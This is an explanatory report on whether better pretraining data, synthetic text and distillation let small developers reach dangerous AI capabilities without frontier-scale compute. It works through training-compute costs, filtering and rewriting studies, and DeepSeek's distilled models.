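# Does data quality let small developers reach dangerous AI capabilities without frontier compute?

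## What does the question mean, and what decides a model's ability?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer builds it by running arithmetic operations over a collection of writing and code, and the total number of operations is the model's training compute. This is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, and the totals are so large that people quote them in powers of ten. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold each year since 2010.

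Governments have based rules on that link. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. They argue that developers can estimate training compute before training starts, that outsiders can check it, and that it tracks cost, so the duties fall on rich companies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, also sees an advantage in sparing small companies, universities and individual researchers.

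That is only an advantage if small companies and individuals cannot build anything dangerous. Heim and Koessler grant that some low-compute models could present significant risks, and that better methods keep lowering the compute a given ability requires. Better training data is one of those methods. So it matters whether a small developer could use good data to produce a dangerous capability without the compute behind a frontier model. A small developer here is a person, group or firm with roughly a thousand to a few million dollars to spend on training. A dangerous capability is an ability that would materially help someone cause serious harm, such as autonomous hacking or help with biological weapons. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date. If a small developer can do this, compute thresholds miss some of the models they are meant to catch, and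 forecasts that only a handful of large laboratories will have dangerous abilities are wrong.

### Counting the operations and pricing them

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a modern system has billions of them. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large corpus, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly each time to reduce the error. Post-training then uses examples and trial and error to shape how the model reasons and acts.

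A simple rule gives the compute for pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) shows where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2 operations. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much work, or another 4 operations.

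The largest part of the computation that the rule leaves out is attention, which relates tokens to one another. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), put attention at typically under 10% of the total for the models it covered. The same paper counts only the parameters that are active for each token. Google's T5 uses half of its parameters on any one token, so its factor is 3 instead of 6. Researchers still rely on the rule. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) applies it to every model in the study but warns that actual compute varies with the implementation.

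Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. If the developer rents Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and each one performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run needs about 58,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs roughly $120,000.

The speed in that sum, 4 × 10^14 (400 trillion) operations a second per chip, is realistic. The H100's theoretical peak is 989.4 trillion, according to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), but real training runs don't get near it because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Meta got between 380 and 430 trillion from each chip, or 38–43% of peak, when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *MLSYSIM* (2026) cites a run on 6,144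 of Google's chips that reached 46.2% of peak. A small team might do worse than Meta because it lacks engineers, or a little better because it has fewer chips to coordinate.

The example's price of $2 an hour is out of date. H100 rents rose by 40% in a run on capacity that SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described in spring 2026. In mid-October, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The example costs about $160,000 at $2.74 and a little over $200,000 at the advertised rate. Two dollars is still a convenient round number, and the error is small compared with the factors of ten that separate classes of developer.

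| Training compute | H100 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 690 | $1,400 | $1,900 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 69,000 | $140,000 | $190,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million | $19 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $140 million | $190 million |

A thousand dollars therefore buys somewhat less than 10^21 FLOP, and three million dollars buys around 2 × 10^24. A small developer's compute falls between those two figures. The upper figure is a fifth of 10^25 and a fiftieth of 10^26. It is also optimistic, because it assumes the whole budget goes into a single successful run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run, leaving out earlier test runs and post-training. Salaries and data add to the cost.

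### What compute buys, and how better data changes the bargain

Researchers measure progress in pretraining by the loss, a number for how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before. Lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, over many orders of magnitude. Relationships of this kind are called scaling laws. In its simplest form theirs reads

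loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is the training compute, well spent, and C₀ is a constant. The exponent is tiny, and that is why frontier models cost so much. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%. To halve the loss a developer would need 2^20 times the compute, about a million times as much. (Later versions of the law add a floor, the loss that remains because language is never fully predictable.)

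By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against the amount of training text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into size. With ten times the budget, they would train a model about five times larger on not quite twice the data. The 2022 Chinchilla study recommended putting a much larger share into data. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that the two teams also counted parameters differently, since Kaplan's left out those that encode the vocabulary and Chinchilla's included them.

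Loss predicts ability less reliably than the scaling curve suggests, so nobody can tell from the curve when a model will become useful to an attacker. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers answer that such jumps are artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. They may be right about the mathematics, but the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters for misuse, because an intrusion into a computer network either works or fails.

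The formula also leaves out what the tokens contain, since it only counts them. Kaplan and colleagues trained all their models on one collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and that had earned at least three points of approval from other users. That was already a crude quality filter, and they say that their numerical constants depend on that dataset. Training on different text shifts the curve, and developers now put great effort into shifting it. They use data curation, which means choosing, filtering, deduplicating and mixing the training text to get more ability from each operation, and they add synthetic data, which is text that a model has written or rewritten.

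The size of the move is called the compute multiplier. It is how many times less training compute the improved method needs to match the old method's result. In a 2026 essay on software progress, the research group Epoch AI calls it the compute efficiency gain and multiplies it by the actual compute to get "effective compute". If better data brings a multiplier of 10, the 7-billion-parameter run above performs like a run of 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP on the old data, saving its owner more than a million dollars. A developer with three million dollars to spend needs a multiplier of about 5 to match a model trained the old way with 10^25 FLOP, and about 50 to match one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

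Those calculations assume that the multiplier is the same at every scale. On a graph of ability against compute, with compute in powers of ten, a constant multiplier shifts the whole line to the left without changing its slope. An improvement can also make the line steeper, in which case the multiplier grows with compute. Epoch AI takes its example from the paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. At 10^15 FLOP, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same loss, and at 3 × 10^16 FLOP it needed 26 times less. Between those two points, the advantage grew about 2.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

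A parallel shift reduces the compute every developer needs by the same factor. A steeper slope gives a larger gain to developers with more compute, so a multiplier measured at a large laboratory's scale would overstate the gain for a small developer with $100,000. A flatter slope would have the opposite effect. The transformer result is a weak basis for predicting how the line will change. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, it implies a total gain of more than 20,000 times, but none of the experiments went above 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI calls an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude heroic. The result also covers only model design, not data. In the same essay, Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for much of the efficiency gained in recent years, perhaps most of it, but is not sure that the numbers add up. Experiments are needed to determine whether better data shifts the line or changes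 its slope.

### Three routes, and whose compute each one uses

A small developer can get to a capable model in three ways, and they differ mostly in who has already paid.

Training from scratch means starting with random parameters and doing all the pretraining oneself. The developer supplies the compute for this, and the table above shows how much it takes. The developer may still benefit indirectly from other people's compute if the corpus contains synthetic data, because someone had to train and run the model that wrote it.

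In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. By the definition above, that is a multiplier of more than thirty. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, so the total compute behind it was closer to 103% of BERT's. Distillation does save compute for the student's developer, but only because somebody else has trained the teacher.

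The student's developer pays for the teacher's outputs, by the token if the teacher is a commercial service. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices fell sharply during 2026 because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, while chip rents rose. These changes favor learning from someone else's model over training from scratch.

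The remaining route is to adapt an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The publisher has paid for the pretraining, so the small developer pays only for further training. Heim and Koessler put this fine-tuning at usually around 1% of the pretraining compute. The largest share they knew of was about 14%, excluding a small robotics model. One per cent of the compute for the 7-billion-parameter example is about 580 chip-hours, or $1,600 at October's price. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, one per cent is 10^24 FLOP, or about $1.9 million, still within a small developer's means. These percentages date from 2024, before developers began to spend heavily on post-training for reasoning, and Epoch AI finds too little public data to say how far that spending has grown. If the published model has already had this post-training, the small developer need not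 repeat all of it.

Enhancements after pretraining can improve a model a lot for the resources they use. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these enhancements improve a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 20 times would.

People also combine these routes. A developer might spend a few thousand dollars to download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on the answers of a stronger commercial one, relying on the compute that two other companies used to train those models. Headlines about someone matching a famous model for so little money usually describe something of this kind. Such results are good evidence of what small developers can obtain, but not of what they could build if the large laboratories stopped publishing weights and selling access.

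### Matching the frontier, or passing a fixed level of danger

"Reaching dangerous capabilities" can mean catching up with the best models. It can also mean passing a fixed level, such as being able to give a novice material help with a biological weapon, however far ahead the best models are by then.

Better data does little to help small developers catch up with the frontier, because large laboratories can use it too. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP at a cost of $190 million, and over the following years better data and methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 100. The same capability now takes 10^24 FLOP and $1.9 million, which a small developer can afford. A frontier laboratory that applies the same improvements to another 10^26 FLOP run gets what would once have taken 10^28 FLOP. The small developer is still a hundred times behind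 in compute, and further behind overall if the laboratory's budget has grown or the improvements work better at scale. But it has reached the dangerous capability, so a wide gap between small models and the best ones does not prove that the small ones are harmless.

Epoch AI concludes that soon after frontier models can help novices develop bioweapons, novices will have the compute to train such models themselves, provided that the required compute falls quickly and others can copy the improvements that reduce it. The second condition is more doubtful for data, because a lab can keep a good dataset secret more easily than an idea. Distillation weakens that protection, because training on a model's outputs passes on some of what the model learned from its developer's data.

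Even a "fixed" level can shift, because how much harm a given ability can do depends partly on what everyone else has done to prepare. Heim and Koessler list society's capacity to cope with attacks among the reasons for moving a threshold up or down over time. In hacking, the defenders may have the frontier model while the attacker has last year's. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* raises the hope of a similar interval, in which the first developers to reach a dangerous capability give others time to build defences before it spreads. The value of that interval depends on its length and on whether a defence exists at all. A software company can patch a flaw within days of its discovery, but there is no equally quick remedy for a population exposed to a new pathogen.

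## How much training compute does better pretraining data save?

The compute saved depends on the data being replaced. Public web corpora improved enough between 2019 and 2025 that small models needed about a twelfth of the compute to reach the same scores on easy tests. The newest methods reduce compute by a factor of two or three compared with the good corpora that anyone can now download. All of these measurements come from models well below frontier scale.

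### From web pages to a training corpus

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A program first extracts the text of each page and discards the code, menus and advertisements around it. Training on each token takes 6 operations per parameter, whether the token comes from an encyclopedia article or a cookie notice, so removing the notices leaves more compute for the articles. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) used a public extraction of Common Crawl's pages from before 2023, which contains 240 trillion tokens.

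Mohri and colleagues applied several simple filtering rules separately to a random sample. Keeping only English left 28.2% of the text. Dropping pages with too much repetition left 45.3%, and dropping pages without at least two common words such as "the" and "with" left 50.4%. Together, those rules and a few similar ones left 13%. Training a model for English tests on the filtered text then uses no compute on other languages or lists of search keywords.

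Developers also remove duplicates, because a model learns less from text it has already seen several times. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports that, in models of 23 to 361 million parameters, repeated text was worth 87–102% as much as fresh text on a second pass. With eight passes, its value fell to about 65% in the models with the most text per parameter, and to zero or below in those with the least. One extra copy of a page therefore does little harm, but training on the same page hundreds of times wastes most of the compute used on it.

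A trained classifier then removes much more of the text. This is a small, fast program that learns from examples to tell good text from ordinary web text and scores every page. For DCLM-Baseline, a widely used public corpus, the good examples were simple explanations from a Reddit forum and a collection of instructions with answers. The corpus's builders chose these by testing which examples led to better scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Deduplication and this classifier reduced Mohri and colleagues' sample to 2.1% of the original.

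Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, ranked web pages by their resemblance to benchmark questions instead of relying on trial and error. They used only the practice questions that come with each benchmark, and removed pages that overlapped with the test questions. Across more than 500 models trained with 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, their selection needed 2.1 times less compute than DCLM-Baseline to reach the same accuracy, and 4.7 times less than web text that had passed only the simple rules. The ratio of these figures suggests that DCLM's own classifier reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 2.2.

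Developers then decide how much of the corpus should be code, books, scientific papers or general web pages. A model that already predicts forum posts well gains little from more of them, so the same amount of compute improves it more when spent on a source it still predicts poorly. The last step, now common, is to have a language model rewrite pages as tutorials or lists of questions and answers, or write new text. Developers hope each token will then carry more information and less noise.

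### Six years of corpora against six years of model design

An experiment published in September 2026 measured the gains from data separately from the gains from model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers took one open model recipe (the architecture and training settings) and one public corpus, then paired every recipe with every corpus. The 2019 recipe was OpenAI's GPT-2, and the 2019 corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. The 2025 recipe came from OLMo 2, an open research model, and the 2025 corpus was UltraFineWeb, which a classifier had selected from a far larger crawl.

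The team trained models of several sizes at each of five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, to find the best size for each budget. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because losses on different corpora aren't comparable. At 10^19 FLOP, the compute multiplier was 12.0 for data and 3.7 for model design.

These two savings do not multiply. Their product is 44, but when the team compared the 2019 corpus and recipe directly with the 2025 corpus and recipe, it found a gain of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years. By that measure, a developer who already has the 2025 corpus saves only another fifth of the compute by adopting the 2025 recipe. The effects on test scores looked closer to additive. Across all 49 combinations, a model that added a fixed effect for the corpus and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variation,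 though each combination was run only once.

A run of 10^19 FLOP costs about $14 at $2 per chip-hour, and even the poorest small developer can afford one nearly a hundred times larger. The team expected the gain from data to shrink in large models. Data quality matters more for a small model because it has little capacity, while a large one can absorb poor text and still learn from the good. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a very large run would have to repeat dozens of times. Frontier laboratories run short of filtered text sooner because they train on up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla study recommends for a model's size, to get models that are cheap to run. Improvements in model design probably gain in value with scale, since many of them exist to keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that a $14 run would not show.

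The experiment left out synthetic data, text commissioned from experts, and all post-training. The 12-fold saving was measured on easy general-knowledge tests, which favored some kinds of text over others. The Pile, a corpus of 22 sources that include medical papers, computer code and patents, scored much worse than OpenWebText. The team's explanation was that familiarity with ordinary English web prose helps on these tests. This makes the result hard to apply to dangerous capabilities, because a corpus rich in science and code can look worse on this measure.

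A researcher had proposed nearly the same test in an August 2025 essay. Forecasters usually divide AI progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else, and the researcher argued that most of the second category is data. The essay's best example was Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture as Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 but far better results. The researcher gave no measurements, but predicted that if someone trained models on each combination of old and new data and old and new methods, at fixed compute, the new data would improve results more than the new methods.

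The prediction held, with data accounting for about two thirds of the two separate gains combined on a multiplicative scale. But the essay was mostly about synthetic mathematics and code, expert answers, and practice environments, all made to teach the tasks that developers test. The experiment included none of these, so it supports the essay's conclusion without testing the reason given for it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the source of the transformer comparison in the previous section, suggests a smaller role for data. It traces 6,930-fold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to specific changes in models and training, which leaves a factor of about three for data and everything else. However, it measured loss on a fixed kind of text, and the benefits of better data show more clearly in what a model can do.

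### Does the saving last as models grow?

Mohri and colleagues tested whether large models can do without filtered data. They trained progressively larger models for progressively longer on a 670-million-token sample of raw Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The raw text produced the worst models when compute was low, but the best once models had at least 330 million parameters and had trained on the text enough times. From runs on larger samples, they estimate that the whole of Common Crawl could overtake the filtered version that keeps 13% of the text at around 10^30 FLOP. That is 10,000 times the 10^26 threshold in the revoked US order, so filtering will continue to help small developers.

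It is less clear how strict the filter should be. Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best filter kept the top 3% of text at 10^20 FLOP and about 30% at 10^23, although the second figure is extrapolated beyond their largest runs. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) also recommends looser filters for models with more compute. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports no clear trend and suggests that the extrapolation may explain the disagreement. But in Mizrahi and colleagues' results, the advantage over strong public corpora stayed between 1.8-fold and 2.8-fold across the range they tested. The best filter may well change with scale, but there is little sign that the saving disappears at 10^22 FLOP.

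Small developers are also less likely than frontier laboratories to run out of good text. The Chinchilla study's rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter. With 2 × 10^24 FLOP, near the top of a small developer's range, that means a model of about 130 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens. The DCLM-Baseline dataset is large enough for this, with 3.8 trillion tokens. A frontier laboratory training a trillion-parameter model would need 20 trillion tokens, and has to repeat text or use lower-quality text.

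Scale also matters if curation only helps a model learn faster. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reaching the same final performance sooner from reaching a higher one. Curation can raise final performance only by correcting a mismatch between the training text and what the test measures. If the two already match, a model that trains for long enough ends up minimizing the same loss that the test records, and curation can't improve on that. The paper estimates the mismatch from a single ordinary training run by comparing the model's loss on the target text with its loss on its own training text, after allowing for how hard each text is to predict.

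Their experiments fit this account. They trained 160-million-parameter models on seven kinds of text and measured perplexity, a form of the loss, so lower is again better. On a test that covered the same seven kinds equally, one of five optimized mixtures led an even split by 3.5 points partway through training, but by the end all five were within noise of the even split. On web text that the training data lacked, the optimized mixtures lowered perplexity from 49.2 to between 40.2 and 41.1, and their lead showed no sign of shrinking. The pattern held at 1.1 billion parameters, the largest size they tried. In a separate mathematics trial, choosing web pages that resembled a set of worked problems raised the average score from 17.2 to 31.3, but choosing pages that resembled ordinary mathematical web text barely raised it.

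Curation may therefore mostly save time for a developer who wants a good general model. Web data is a poor match for a single specialized ability, so a developer who wants one could get a lasting improvement from curation. Wang and colleagues did not test hazardous subjects, and 1.1 billion parameters is small, so their results are only a reason to be careful with averages over general benchmarks.

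### Textbooks written by models

Microsoft's phi models, which began in 2023, were the strongest early case for having a model write the training text. The TinyStories project had just shown that simple stories by GPT-4 could teach an untrained small model to write. Microsoft's researchers had large models write textbook-style material and trained small models on it together with web text. *BeyondWeb* (DatologyAI, 2025) reports that phi models with under 2 billion parameters outperformed models up to ten times larger while using a fraction of the training compute. In their later report on phi-4, Microsoft's researchers argued that model-written text helps reasoning most once a large training budget has exhausted the benefits of web text. They also acknowledged that this synthetic text is weaker on facts and can make a model fabricate more, as Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) recount in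 *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*.

Synthetic textbooks have worked less well for other groups. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, released a similar open corpus called Cosmopedia. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on various corpora. Models trained on Cosmopedia averaged 10.3 points over twelve benchmarks, compared with 13.8 for those trained on DCLM's web text. Kang and colleagues, working mainly at Meta, found that training on generated textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss than training on raw web text. A blend with one third textbooks did beat web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but the advantage seemed to fade in larger models. They interpret this as the pattern predicted by theorists of "model collapse", in which models deteriorate by learning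 from other models' narrower output. Both groups used textbooks generated by models weaker than GPT-4, so their results don't refute the phi results.

Rewriting existing pages has worked better. Kang and colleagues replaced a third of their web text with rewritten pages and reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets, with no sign of model collapse. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text. Niklaus and colleagues also got better results from mixing rewritten and original text. They found that using rewriting models larger than about a billion parameters helped little, and that varied output mattered more than following instructions closely. One model followed the instructions in every sampled output, but 115 of its 1,000 texts opened with the same introduction. Training on text from another model, which finished only 68% of its solutions,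 gave higher scores.

Somebody has to pay for the writing. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, add it to the bill:

total compute = 6 × parameters × tokens + 4 × rewriter's parameters × rewritten tokens

The 4 in the formula is the sum of 2 operations per parameter to read the original page and 2 to write the new one. Kang and colleagues did not count the compute used for rewriting. Their rewriter had 7 billion parameters, so by the formula, rewriting one third of the text for a 1-billion-parameter student multiplies total compute by about 2.6 and reduces the saving from 5-to-10-fold to 2-to-4-fold. For a 3-billion-parameter student, the saving would be 3-to-7-fold.

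When Roberts and colleagues counted the compute used for rewriting, they found that the best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22, because rewriting takes less compute relative to training as the student gets bigger. Their largest model, trained with 10^22 FLOP, beat its rewriter at predicting 10 of 16 kinds of text. But Hugging Face had already used about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train that rewriter, eleven times the student's total compute, which the formula leaves out. The rewriter had also been trained on better mathematics and code than the student's web pages contained, and for those subjects the best share of rewritten text rose to 100%, so rewriting can be a form of distillation.

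In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues used a rewriter that was the same size as the student and had been trained on the same 5 billion tokens. Its only help from a stronger model was a small set of examples showing how to rewrite. Students with up to 3 billion parameters still did better with the rewritten text than they could by training repeatedly on the originals. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from training on the same material in a new form.

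Small developers can avoid the cost of generating training text when someone else publishes it. Niklaus and colleagues used about 14,700 H100-hours, or $29,000 at $2 an hour, to produce a 486-billion-token corpus that anyone can download. An earlier project generated 400 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model, which took about 352,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $700,000 at the same rate.

DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, also reports large savings from rewriting. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on its rewritten text needed 23 billion tokens to match the accuracy of one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly curated web corpus. It needed 66 billion to match the same amount of training on Nemotron-Synth, Nvidia's rewritten corpus. These figures include only training tokens, not the compute used to rewrite the text.

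| Better data | Starting point | Largest runs | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 public corpus | 2019 public corpus | 10^19 FLOP | 12.0× |
| Benchmark-like pages (Mizrahi and colleagues) | Web text after simple rules | 10^22 FLOP | 4.7× |
| Benchmark-like pages (Mizrahi and colleagues) | DCLM-Baseline | 10^22 FLOP | 2.1× |
| One third rewritten (Kang and colleagues) | Raw web text | about 10^21 FLOP | 5–10×, before writing costs |
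| Rewritten pages (DatologyAI) | RedPajama | about 10^22 FLOP | 7.7×, before writing costs |
| Rewritten pages (DatologyAI) | Nemotron-Synth | about 10^22 FLOP | 2.7×, before writing costs |

The large multipliers all come from comparisons with weak baseline datasets, and multiplying the rows together would count the same improvement several times. In the previous section, a developer with $3 million could afford 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so it needed a multiplier of about 5 to match a model trained the old way with 10^25 FLOP. Several rows reach 5, but only relative to raw, lightly curated or 2019 data, and a recent frontier model was also trained on good data. Against a rival using corpora as good as today's public ones, a multiplier of 2.7 would make the developer's compute equivalent to 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about half of what it needs.

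### Learning the subject or practicing for the test

Synthetic text often has the same question-and-answer format as benchmarks. The rewritten corpus of Niklaus and colleagues, for example, contains many question-and-answer pairs. In their experiments, training on pages rewritten as tables with a question attached raised a reading-comprehension score by 18.7 points over DCLM, but lowered the score on a test of everyday common sense from 9.3 to 7.7. They warn against confusing data that matches a benchmark's format with data that is better in general.

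A worse possibility is contamination, in which test questions turn up in the training data. The usual check is to search for long runs of shared words. Niklaus and colleagues found 735 suspect documents per billion tokens this way in their rewritten text, fewer than the 841 in the web pages it came from. That is weak reassurance, because the search can miss test questions whose wording changed in the rewriting.

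*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that reworded benchmark questions were widespread in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had worked hard to filter out duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on such near-copies raised accuracy on one reasoning benchmark by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on a comparison benchmark did not change. The improvement on a programming benchmark carried over to a second one, so at least some of what the model learned there was programming skill.

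The best reply to the objection is to measure how well a model predicts ordinary text instead of how well it does on quizzes. Kang and colleagues measured their 5-to-10-fold saving that way, and Roberts and colleagues also found improvements in predicting websites, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers. Mizrahi and colleagues selected pages that resembled 39 benchmarks and tested on ten different ones, and their models still matched or beat those trained on the standard corpora. When they selected pages that resembled the benchmarks they would test on, the models did best on those benchmarks but lost some of their broader ability.

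So the gains are partly real, but the benchmark-based rows of the table probably overstate them by an amount nobody has measured. The measurements cover prose, general knowledge, school-level science and short programming exercises, but no tasks closer to misuse, such as breaking into a computer network or working in a biology laboratory. Data that cuts compute tenfold for science quizzes could save much less on those tasks.

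### Automating the curator

Curation also takes skilled people, which a small developer may lack. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the job to coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own. The main task was fine-tuning a model that answers questions about images. The agents had to pick 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000, train the model on them, look at the scores and try again. Training on 10,000 random examples gave 37% of the improvement that the full pool gives. The agents with the best guidance averaged 63% by selection alone, about as much as 200,000 random examples gave. An agent that could also rewrite its examples with another model reached 71% after 20 rounds.

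Without instructions on which methods to use, the agents mostly adjusted the proportions of different sources. They did best when the instructions forced them to adapt a published method in every round. In a small pretraining trial on images with captions, an agent without such instructions also beat the best filter that people had designed for the task. Using agents this way saves labor more than compute, at least the first time. Twenty rounds of training on 10,000 examples add up to 200,000, nearly a third of the full pool, and the agent and its rewriting model use additional compute.

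## How much can a small model learn from a stronger one?

A developer can spend a few thousand dollars on computing to give a published mid-sized model most of a stronger model's skill at competition mathematics. The mid-sized model gains much less of the stronger model's factual knowledge, and some models are too small to learn a given task at all.

### How a student learns from a teacher

In the original form of distillation, the student matches the teacher's probabilities. A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picking one. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 6%. An ordinary text contains only the word that came next. The teacher's probabilities also tell the student that Sydney is a plausible mistake and that "banana" isn't. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Teacher-Student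 Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation*, use the standard penalty for a mismatch at one position in the text:

penalty = sum over all tokens of: teacher's probability × log (teacher's probability / student's probability)

The penalty is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows when the student assigns too little probability to tokens that have a high probability under the teacher. Computing it requires the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. In practice, the developer needs the teacher's weights to get these, because commercial services show the probabilities of a few top tokens at most. The method is also harder to use when the two models divide text into different tokens.

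A developer who lacks the teacher's weights can send the teacher questions, collect its written answers, and fine-tune the student to predict them token by token. Anyone with an account can do this, and someone who downloads a published set of answers doesn't need one. Anthropic has accused rivals of doing it to its models on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that "distillation" strictly means matching the teacher's probabilities, but most people now use the word for training on written outputs too.

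The most useful output for training a smaller model is often the reasoning trace, the long working a model writes before its final answer. Several companies now hide the trace or show only a summary. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that a small student model still learned something from summaries, though less than from full traces.

Both methods have a weakness because the student trains only on text that it did not write. When it later generates text on its own and makes an early mistake, it has to continue from a mistake unlike anything in its training. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher gives its probabilities at each position. Training then penalizes the student for choosing tokens to which the teacher assigned low probability. This again requires the teacher's weights, and the developer has to run the teacher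 throughout training. A cruder version, in which the teacher grades or corrects each attempt in words, needs only an ordinary user account.

### DeepSeek's students

The best-documented case dates from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. R1's scores rivaled those of OpenAI's o1 at the time, though it is no longer near the frontier. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company achieved those scores mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. DeepSeek then used R1 to train six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families.

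For each problem, DeepSeek's researchers sampled several solutions, kept only the correct ones, and threw out those that mixed languages or were hard to read. This gave them about 600,000 reasoning examples, and they added 200,000 on writing, translation and other everyday tasks. The student models trained only on these texts, according to the supplement *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Epoch AI writes in its essay that they also learned from R1's probabilities, which conflicts with DeepSeek's account. So a paying customer would have all the access needed for this result, provided that the service shows the model's reasoning.

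| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
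| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | not published | 16.0% | 78.3% | 65.0% |

AIME is an American competition for strong high-school students, and MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics at doctoral level. The 32-billion-parameter student reached 91% of its teacher's score on AIME, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student reached 36%. On MATH, even the smallest student reached 86%. How much a small student seems to have learned therefore depends heavily on how hard the test is, and a test on which the teacher is nearly perfect hides most of the difference between them.

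The smallest student also beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best commercial models of 2024, on both mathematics tests, but it scored far lower than Sonnet on GPQA. Each GPQA question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and the student scored less than nine percentage points above that.

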